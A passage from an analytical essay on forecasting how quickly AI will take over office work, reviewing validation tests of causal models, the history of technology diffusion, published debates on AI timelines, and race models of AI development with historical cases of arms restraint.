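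## How well causal predictions have held up in new settings

Whether a mechanism is stable enough to forecast with is partly an empirical question. Researchers have sometimes used only data from before a change, or from other places, to predict what would happen in a new setting, and then compared the prediction with the outcome. Some of these tests involve an option or policy that nobody in the data had faced, which makes them especially relevant to the office question.

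### A railway before it opened

The economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) while it was still under construction around San Francisco. Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which assume that the flow of travellers between two zones is proportional to the zones' sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that it was very hard to get a useful answer about a new rail system from such a model. He modelled the choices of individual commuters instead.

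In a model of this kind, the probability that a commuter chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

where V_i is a score for the option. The score adds up features such as cost, minutes on board and minutes of walking, each multiplied by a weight. Researchers estimate the weights from the choices people already make between cars, carpools and buses. BART then enters as a new combination of familiar features. The researchers work out its fares and travel times, apply the old weights and include its score in the sum.

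That leaves out unmeasured features such as comfort. For one version of the model, described in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977), Kenneth Train assumed that driving to a BART station was like driving to a bus stop in every unmeasured respect, and that reaching BART on foot or by bus was like walking to a bus.

The formula also implies that a new option takes customers from all the others in proportion to their current shares. Suppose three quarters of commuters drive, one quarter take the bus, and a new rail line gets the same score as the bus. The formula predicts that 60% will drive, 20% will take the bus and 20% will take the train. If the line attracts only people who would otherwise take the bus, 75% will still drive, and public transport's share will be 25% rather than the predicted 40%.

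McFadden and Train each compared forecasts from pre-BART data with what commuters did after the system opened:

| Share of work trips | McFadden, forecast | McFadden, actual | Train, forecast | Train, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 6.8% |

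McFadden's forecast of 6.3% for BART was much more accurate than the official forecast of about 15%. But McFadden writes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would take the bus.

Train's forecast for BART was nearly twice the actual share, and the whole excess came from commuters predicted to walk to BART. The model put them at 7.5% of all commuters, but only 0.6% did so. Two models without the rule about proportional switching still overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original, so the rule explained only part of the error. Train also found no significant evidence that commuters weighed time on board, walking or waiting differently for BART than for buses. But in a model fitted to data from after the opening, walking to BART was significantly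 less attractive than its measured features implied. The old weights seem to have carried over, but the new option seems to have had a drawback that the original model left out.

The samples were also small. The 0.6% who walked to BART were four people, which implies a sample of about 635. In a sample that size, chance alone could easily move BART's observed share by two percentage points in either direction. If McFadden's sample was similar in size, agreement to within a tenth of a point was partly luck. The BART figure was also the most accurate of the four in that forecast, which missed the share driving alone by four points.

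### A subsidy no family had received

In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) predicted the effect of school payments in Mexico's Progresa programme using data from families who had never received them. Unlike McFadden's commuters, who already paid fares, these families faced no direct price for school that varied between them, so the researchers couldn't observe how parents responded to a higher or lower price.

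The wage a child could earn did vary. Take a family with an income of 100 and a child who could earn 30. If the government offers a school subsidy of 10, the family has 110 when the child goes to school and 130 when the child works. An unsubsidised family with an income of 110 and a child who could earn 20 faces the same choice. As long as parents treat a peso of subsidy like any other peso, researchers can learn how families would respond to the subsidy by comparing those with different incomes and child wages.

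Todd and Wolpin used this variation in a much larger model, in which couples decide each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, works or stays at home. The programme's organisers had randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the payments or serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model using data from the control families and, before payments began, from families in the other villages. They then compared its predictions with what happened in the villages that were paid.

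For children aged 12 to 15, the predicted attendance rates under the subsidy were within one percentage point of the observed rates, which were roughly 75% for both girls and boys. Predicting the subsidy's effect is a harder test, since most of these children would have gone to school anyway. Using the treatment families' circumstances in 1997, the model predicted a rise of 10.1 percentage points for girls, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points depending on the comparison. The predicted rise for boys was about as large, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

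The model predicted the boys' attendance rate correctly even though it overstated the subsidy's effect, probably because it also underestimated attendance without the subsidy by a few points, which roughly offset the error. The errors did not offset each other for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. The model overpredicted attendance in this group by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the experiment measured the subsidy's effect on them imprecisely.

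Accuracy also fell over longer periods. Todd and Wolpin's predictions of attendance without the subsidy were off by at most 5 percentage points for children aged 12 to 15 when they started from a family's circumstances a year earlier. The predictions were 6 to 10 points too low when they started from what was known at the parents' marriage, 8 to 38 years earlier.

The test covered a new policy but not a new population. Random assignment made the two groups of villages alike, so the model only had to predict how people would respond to receiving money in an unfamiliar way. Lucas recommended structural models for this kind of policy change, and this one predicted the response fairly well.

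Todd and Wolpin mention two earlier studies that compared structural models with simpler statistical ones. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) forecast how many workers would leave a firm that offered a bonus for retiring, and their structural model did better. Keane and Wolpin (1997) forecast young men's occupations, and their structural model did better for white-collar work but worse for blue-collar work.

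### Airline mergers

Economists use similar models to predict how a merger will affect prices, with less success. An airline that raises its fares loses some passengers to rivals. If it merges with one of those rivals, the combined company keeps the passengers who switch between them, so raising fares becomes more profitable.

*Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (Chiang, Collison and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard method for simulating an airline merger. Economists estimate how passengers respond to fares and assume a form of competition, usually that each airline sets its most profitable fares given its rivals' fares. That assumption implies a profit margin for each airline, and they subtract this margin from the fare to get the airline's costs. They then recalculate fares with the merging airlines under one owner. They keep the form of competition the same throughout,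 and they also hold costs fixed unless they specify a change.

Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, simulated five American airline mergers of the 1980s and found that the simulations generally didn't forecast fares accurately. Most of the unexplained change in fares came from the supply side, and Peters concluded that an important reason was that airlines competed differently than the simulations assumed. An earlier version of the study also found that simulated fares were quite sensitive to the choice of demand model.

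Chiang and colleagues replaced the assumption about competition with a neural network that learns from past data how fares depend on demand, costs, and the number and ownership of competing airlines. They tested it on the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways. The mean squared error of its predicted fares was 67, compared with 366 for the standard method. The network predicted a median fare increase of 2.05% and the standard method predicted 1.45%, while the estimated actual increase was 2.92%. But the network needs past data with plenty of variation. Chiang and colleagues say that methods based more on theory may be better if a merger would create a market radically unlike earlier ones.

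Even the actual effect of a merger is uncertain, because nobody observes what fares would have been without it. Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto (2025), in *Bridging Retrospective and Prospective Merger Analyses*, studied this merger and two others. A widely used comparison with unaffected routes gave an estimated fare reduction of 4% to 7.5%, but the effect almost disappeared when they changed how the comparison handled trends over time. Estimates of what happened can therefore differ by more than the two forecasts that Chiang and colleagues compared.

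A larger test gives a more favourable picture of merger simulation. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026) examined 101 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods. Predicted price changes were typically larger than the actual ones, but the simulations were better at identifying the mergers with large price changes than simpler approximations or rules of thumb about market structure. They would therefore have been more useful for deciding which mergers to investigate than for estimating how much consumers would pay.

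### Moving results between sites

Researchers who have run the same study in many places can hide the result from one place and try to predict it from the others. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015), in *From Local to Global*, did this with a natural experiment on family size. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, and the children's sex is close to random. Researchers can therefore measure how having two children of the same sex affects family size and mothers' work in many countries and years.

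Dehejia and colleagues found that prediction error did not steadily approach zero as they added evidence if they extrapolated from all of it indiscriminately. The error did approach zero when they chose the most suitable reference setting for each target, but individual predictions still missed by amounts that were large relative to the effect. A follow-up, *Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation*, used 139 censuses from different countries and years to predict how an additional child affects mothers' employment. The predictions were reasonably good with enough reference censuses, and better where the target resembled the reference settings.

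Psychology provides a test under more controlled conditions. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same experiments as exactly as they could. Jin and colleagues treated one laboratory as the source and another as the target. They calculated a range that should contain the target's result, using participants' characteristics from both laboratories but results only from the source.

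Predicted ranges too rarely contained the actual result when they ignored differences between laboratories. Reweighting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views did not solve the problem. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which changes in participants' measured characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

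The measured differences still helped to estimate how large the unexplained ones might be. On a suitable standardised scale, the unexplained difference between two laboratories was often smaller than the difference in their participants' characteristics. Jin and colleagues used this pattern to set the width of their ranges, which contained the target results about as often as they should and were much narrower than worst-case ranges. They suggest that the pattern arises when two sites differ in many small, accidental ways, and warn that it may not hold when, for example, one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people. The difference between AI and earlier office technology is more like that change in recruitment than like many small accidental differences.

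Organisations choose where to try something first. Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) examined letters that encourage American households to save energy, partly by comparing their use with their neighbours'. It used data from 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Even with detailed data on individual households, predictions from the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had been more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities had also started with heavy users, who had more to save.

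Each of those early trials was a sound randomised experiment, but the results from ten of them were still misleading about the rest of the country. Studies of the enthusiastic firms that adopt AI first could be misleading in the same way.

The organisation that runs a programme can matter as much as the place. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested a scheme that gave schools extra teachers on short contracts. Earlier trials run by charities had found that such teachers raised test scores. The new trial randomly assigned schools teachers whose contracts came from either an international charity or the Kenyan government. Test scores rose when the charity ran the scheme, but the scheme had no effect when the government ran it, even though the contracts were identical.

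Differences in the teachers' measured characteristics explained little of this gap. The evidence pointed to delays and political and bureaucratic opposition. Teachers also seem to have understood the same contract differently depending on who offered it. A selection diagram could represent this with a marker on how the contract affects teachers' behaviour, but an analyst who described the treatment only as "a teacher on a short contract" would have had no reason to add that marker.

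### Predicting an outcome and predicting an intervention

The results from machine learning seem at first to count against causal methods. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they trained some models only on features that plausibly caused the outcome and others on every available feature, then tested them all on a different population. The models with all the features were more accurate every time, in both the original population and the new one, and their accuracy didn't fall further between the two than the other models' did.

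These tasks involved predicting an outcome from observations, which doesn't require knowing what an intervention would do. Suppose a forecaster wants to identify which firms in another country use AI for most of their office work. Job advertisements that ask for AI skills are mostly a consequence of using AI, but they predict it well as long as firms in both countries advertise in similar ways. A model restricted to causes would have to ignore them. However, paying firms to post such advertisements would not make them use AI. With Z for the advertisements and Y for AI use, identifying the firms requires P*(y | z), while predicting the effect of the payment requires P*(y | do(z)).

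A second reason is that ordinary populations may differ far less than the worst case that causal models protect against. A model based on all the direct causes of an outcome keeps working however much everything else changes, as long as the process that determines the outcome from those causes stays the same. In the handwritten-digit test described earlier, an ordinary classifier could do far worse than guessing only because the researchers allowed the link between colour and digit to change in any way.

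Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular tests don't include the kind of change that would make misleading clues harmful. A method that avoids such clues can't show its advantage on those tests, which is a good reason not to treat results like those of Nastl and Hardt as a general verdict on causal methods. But their argument doesn't show that harmful changes are common in practice, and a forecaster who discards useful clues to guard against a change that never happens will be less accurate.

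For the office question, current surveys and job advertisements may be enough to predict which firms will be using more AI next year. But a large jump in what AI can do resembles an intervention, and the correlations behind those predictions could stop holding. For example, firms might stop advertising for AI skills once using AI no longer takes any skill.

### Species in new climates

Ecologists have directly compared correlational and process-based models of species' ranges, under changes much larger than the differences between ordinary human populations. A correlational model is fitted to the climates where a species lives. A process-based model represents how climate affects the organism, for instance its growth or survival.

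*Predictive ability of a process-based versus a correlative species distribution model* (Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of model on 664 Australian eucalypt and acacia species, fitting them to data from Australia and then predicting where the species would grow in other parts of the world where people had introduced them. The correlative model described the Australian ranges better, but the process-based model predicted the overseas ranges better, so choosing between them by their fit to the Australian data would have led to worse predictions overseas.

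Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections Amid Rapid Climate Change*, tested models of five European tree species against the trees' ranges over the past 12,000 years. As the climate became less like the present one, the correlational models' performance fell twice as fast as the process-based models' performance.

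The process-based models still lost accuracy, though more slowly, and trees are a favourable case for them. Frost probably damages trees in much the same way as it did 12,000 years ago, but managers can change how they decide what to buy within a few years. The ecological results therefore support using mechanisms to predict outcomes in unfamiliar conditions only where those mechanisms are stable.

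### When causal structure helped

Many of these studies didn't compare the causal forecast with a simple alternative, so it is hard to tell how much the causal structure contributed. Where researchers did compare them, causal structure tended to help when someone had changed people's incentives or when conditions moved outside the range of the data. It helped with the retirement bonus, with ranking mergers and with trees in unfamiliar climates. For ordinary differences between populations, Nastl and Hardt found that restricting a model to causes made its predictions worse.

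The largest errors came from factors the analysts had left out or held fixed, such as whatever put people off walking to BART, the way airlines compete, and who employs a teacher. More data on the included variables would not have corrected these errors. The researchers mostly identified the cause of an error only after seeing the outcome.

People are also more likely to retell successful forecasts than failed ones. In his article, McFadden reports the 6.3% forecast but not the 12.3% forecast from Train's version of the model. Studies that count every case in a large set are less prone to this problem, although the merger study could include only mergers that went ahead. Predictions were typically too high for the 101 mergers, and they were also too high for the later sites in the energy trials. A forecaster who relied on the famous successes would probably overestimate how accurate predictions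 are and, at least in cases like these, how large the effects will be.

McFadden's approach could still be a starting point for the office question. Firms already choose between employees, software and outside contractors, and those choices show how much weight they give to cost, speed and errors. An analyst could score a future AI service on the same features. Train's result suggests leaving a wide margin of error for features that the existing options don't have, such as uncertainty about who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake. The margin should probably be wider than the errors in these tests, because even the commuters who faced a new railway were only choosing how to make the same journey to the same job.

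## How technologies spread from first use to wide use

A firm that takes up a new technology usually has more to change than a commuter who switches from a bus to a train. **Diffusion** is the spread of a technology from first use to wide and intensive use, and its history suggests a chain like this one:

working technology → falling cost → complementary investment and reorganisation → learning from other users → wide use → measured output

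Complementary investment is spending on whatever else a technology needs to become useful, such as new buildings, software or training. The links overlap, since early users find faults that developers then fix, but separating them helps show where past delays arose. The mean lag of 47 years that Comin and Hobijn estimated ends when a technology arrives in a country, so it covers only the start of the chain. A country could have electric motors for decades before most of its factories gained much from them.

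### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) summarises the economic historian Paul David's analysis of the later part of the chain. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Inertia was part of the reason, but electrification also brought factory owners no large gain in efficiency until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to reorganise work and change how they controlled production, and they could learn what worked only by experimenting. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so owners had to hire and train them differently.

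According to this account, most of the delay came from reorganisation and learning. But the owners who rebuilt may have been the ones who would have prospered anyway, and the same concern applies to retraining in the software example.

Learning from other users has a standard mathematical form. Let p be the share of firms that have adopted a technology, and suppose that the remaining firms become more likely to adopt as p rises:

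dp/dt = b p (1 − p)

The constant b measures how fast firms learn from one another. The solution is an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes to get from p₁ to p₂ is

(1/b) × ln[p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂))]

If b is 0.5 a year, adoption takes 9.2 years to rise from 1% to 50%. A technology that reaches 10% of firms as soon as it goes on sale gets to 50% in 4.4 years, nearly five years sooner. Only a higher b would shorten those 4.4 years. The value of b is probably much higher for trying a technology than for rebuilding a department around it, because a firm can copy a competitor's subscription much more easily than the competitor's way of working.

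The last link, from wide use to measured output, can add its own delay, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the **productivity J-curve**. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around a new technology. Measured output falls to 90 units a year because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. If the redesign then raises the output of all 100 workers by a fifth, measured output rises to 120. If the statisticians had counted the redesign as output worth the 10 units a year the firm gave up, they would have recorded no dip.

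The J-curve makes low productivity figures hard to interpret. For the first two years, this firm's accounts would look the same as those of a firm whose redesign was going to fail. A forecaster who attributes disappointing figures to hidden investment therefore needs separate evidence that firms are making that investment.

### Links that may be shorter for AI

AI reaches users over existing networks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the internet of the 1990s. People who wanted to go online first had to wait for computer prices to fall, and then put up with slow, expensive connections and few websites. They learned to use the internet gradually, as it improved. Developers can now give a new AI capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day they release it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes one source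 of delay, but think it has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because people take a long time to change their habits and organisations take even longer.

People can also give AI systems instructions in plain language. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats this as very important. Scott Alexander wrote the reply and also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. He argues that AI fits into existing work almost as easily as a paralegal fits into a lawyer's. A hospital that bought an older prediction tool needed meetings, a contract, IT specialists and training sessions, whereas a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone.

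The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures are so far apart that they probably measure different things, and neither shows how much of a doctor's work AI does.

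The biggest change would come if AI integrated itself into firms, because that would affect the link that delayed electricity's spread. There is little evidence of this so far. According to the same guide, OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations, which suggests that people still did much of this work in 2025.

### Limits that may persist

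Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of a technology into four stages: inventing methods, building products, early adoption, and adapting organisations and laws. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, and that a better AI model removes few of the limits on the later stages.

Reliability is one such limit. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, points out that an AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks might always succeed at the same 70%, in which case a firm can safely hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, so that somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan's team measured how consistent agents were, how well they coped with small changes, whether they recognised their own mistakes and how much damage their failures did. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but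 reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

The work that AI doesn't speed up is also a limit. Narayanan splits software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, a 30-day project would still take 20 days. But this holds only if AI can't do the other two parts, and the office question is about systems that can do most office tasks, probably including some of the work in those parts.

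Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concludes that AI developers will have to learn this knowledge sector by sector, and for complex tasks perhaps firm by firm. That would keep b low in the diffusion equation. Alexander replies that this assumes AI will always need far more examples than a person does. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to learn what teenagers learn in a few months, but he sees no reason why AI systems shouldn't come to learn as quickly as people.

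This answers the point about the amount of data better than the point about access to it. New employees learn a firm's habits quickly, in part because colleagues answer their questions and let them watch. An AI system would need similar access, which some firms may refuse because they don't want to share sensitive information.

Mistakes can do especially serious harm in medicine and criminal justice. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Doctors must also consider malpractice claims, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants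 that AI spreads slowly in such fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its overall impact.

Alexander goes further and calls these examples a relic of the 2010s, when prediction tools were among the few useful kinds of AI. He thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace and the most careful ones matter much less. That may be right for the *AI 2027* scenario, which depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. It helps less with the office question, which is about most firms, because aggressive adopters affect a typical firm only if it copies them or loses business to them.

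The companies that run AI models need data centres and electricity, so energy is a constraint on them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, list energy infrastructure among the things that automation makes more necessary. According to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), companies' AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, and US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Suppliers have taken on much of an investment that users of earlier technologies often had to make themselves, so firms that use AI can start cheaply. But a shortage of power or chips could still limit how much work these firms hand over to AI, or raise the price of doing so.

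### Where the two sides stand

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors accept that AI will spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if somebody develops and deploys such a system within a decade, it won't behave like a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build one without long experience of the outside world, and gaining that experience would limit the pace.

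The office question falls between these two cases. A system that can do most office tasks may be less reliable than a good employee, or worse at learning how a particular firm works. The joint statement doesn't settle how fast firms would adopt such a system. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives, especially if the transition is long.

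Both sides published new statements on 10 November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They treat existing institutions as changeable, and want to study, for example, how to make drug testing faster.

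In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They base this largely on evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. This is a large shift from a year earlier, when the three *AI 2027* authors who signed the joint statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, a roughly similar milestone.

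These two statements are mostly about different links. Lifland and colleagues forecast when the technology will work, while Kapoor and colleagues describe what slows its effects afterwards. Both could be right, in which case the period in the office question would begin soon but might last many years.

### First use and intensive use

First use of AI has spread fast. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores how much people used each technology and how expensive computers were. People who had paid for a computer probably used it more than people who occasionally try a free chatbot. In the same study, generative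 AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024.

The office question is about how much of a firm's work AI does, and hours come much closer to measuring that than the number of users does. Alexander thinks hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and this is a fair point about influence.

Recent surveys of American workers separate occasional from frequent use. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) report figures from research involving Gallup. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026.

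| Use of AI at work in the United States | Share of workers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 53% | Kemp |
| At least monthly | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| At least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
| Daily | 16% | Kemp |
| Saves the worker eight or more hours a week | 9% | Lazer and colleagues |

The 9% in the last row account for more than half of the hours that workers say AI saves them. If they save an average of ten hours each a week, the total is less than 1.8 hours a week per worker, or under 5% of a 40-hour week. These are workers' own estimates, and an hour saved adds to output only if the worker uses it productively.

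Lichtenberg reports that 25.0% of US establishments use AI and that 28.2% expect to within six months. The expectations firms reported six months earlier turned out 2.3 percentage points too low. Firms' plans therefore look like a reasonable, if somewhat cautious, guide to near-term use, and they show no sudden jump. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share had stopped rising.

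These figures suggest that the delays in access and the initial costs that slowed earlier technologies don't apply to AI. Over a billion people started using it without buying new equipment or waiting for a new network.

The delays from reorganisation and learning look more likely to carry over. Fewer than a third of the employees who use AI at work use it daily. Kemp also reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in how much they collaborate, as one would expect if people were fitting AI into their old ways of working. Adoption has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees, even though they can buy the same cheap tools as everyone else. In computing and publishing, where staff already have many of the relevant skills, more than 60% of firms use AI.

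These patterns may have other explanations. Software firms may use AI more because it is unusually good at writing software, and small businesses may use it less because many have little office work to hand over. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that AI users are more likely than other workers to have good jobs already, so any advantage they have over non-users may not come from AI.

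It is too early to tell from profit and productivity figures whether the electricity pattern will repeat. ChatGPT is four years old, and four years after Edison's first station opened, nearly all of the delay that David described was still to come. Similarly, according to Narayanan's slides, the internet took a few decades to change most office work and had only small effects on productivity. Wide but shallow use with little measured benefit is consistent with the early years of a slow technology, but also with a technology about to spread much faster.

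A larger problem is that there are two possible reasons why few firms use AI intensively today. Firms may be slow to reorganise around work that AI can already do, or AI may not yet do the work well enough to justify reorganising. If the second reason is the main one, we can learn very little from current data about how firms will respond once AI does the work well enough. The effect of liability is also hard to test while a person usually checks AI's work and takes responsibility for it. We also can't observe whether a much more capable system would do most of the work of integrating itself into a firm.

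Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes a small case in which the capability already existed and only one obstacle to its use remained. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. Users had been slow to learn a very simple step, but OpenAI removed it for all of them at once. It is much less certain that AI companies can do the same for a firm's approval procedures or undocumented habits, and the length of the delay in the office question depends heavily on whether they can.

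## Incentives to build, race and hold back

How hard AI companies work to remove such obstacles depends on what they expect to gain and how close they think their rivals are. The same incentives affect how soon AI will be able to do most office tasks, and so when the period in the office question begins. The mechanism has two parts:

expected profit or strategic advantage → investment → faster progress

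fear of a rival → faster progress and less spending on safety

Ordinary economics explains why a company would build more data centres. If winning a market is worth $1 trillion to a company, and another data centre raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, the company should be willing to pay up to $10 billion for it. It is less obvious why a company would neglect safety, because it may also harm itself by doing so.

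### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a disaster.

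Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. The payoffs then work out as follows:

| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 59.5% | 0.536 | 0.405 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

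Team A gains by cutting its safety to 0.9 while B stays at 1. B then does better by matching the cut, and the two keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. Below that, the extra risk of disaster outweighs the better chance of winning. At 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both had stayed at full safety.

In general, teams that don't know anyone's capabilities settle at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and e at 0.5, neither has a reason to cut safety. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting safety.

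Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. If both teams in the example know their own and each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

In this model, safety can only slow a team down, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it can also help a company compete. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If safety attracts staff and customers, it can raise a team's score as well as lower it. However, this is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he also calls the race to the bottom "very real".

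An agreement to stay at full safety would double both teams' payoffs, provided each could tell whether the other was complying. Restraint should therefore be easiest when few actors could build the technology, violations are visible, and being first brings only modest private gains. Shared fear of harm should also help, but it may not be enough, since the teams in the example race even though a disaster is the worst outcome for both.

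### When countries and companies held back

Fear of a rival drove the atomic bomb project. Refugee physicists warned the American government in 1939 that Germany might build such a weapon, and the United States went on to spend about $2 billion building its own. Germany had scaled back its work in 1942. American investigators had good evidence of this by late 1944, but the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving it. What the Americans believed about Germany mattered at first, and later the project had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan. Fisher and Severini (2025) similarly argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to build it first, whether or not the belief is right.

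In 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining. The authority would carry out inspections, and no country could veto its penalties. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to the inspections and the loss of its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Few countries could have built a bomb at the time, and people in all of them feared nuclear war. But the strategic advantage of having the bomb was enormous, and a closed country that refused inspectors could hide its work.

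Later efforts to stop the bomb from spreading did much better. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Several countries that held back, such as West Germany and Japan, had the industry to build a bomb and a powerful enemy nearby. They also had an American promise of protection, which made their own bomb less valuable, and they accepted international inspections. This seems to be the best evidence that governments can weaken a strong incentive to build the bomb, although it took a superpower willing to offer protection.

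The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, when its incentive to keep them was fairly weak. It had nuclear weapons, germs are slow and unpredictable, and poorer countries could have copied an American programme cheaply. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. If a programme of that size could stay hidden for so long after a fatal accident, a ban without inspections can't be relied on when one party wants the weapon badly enough.

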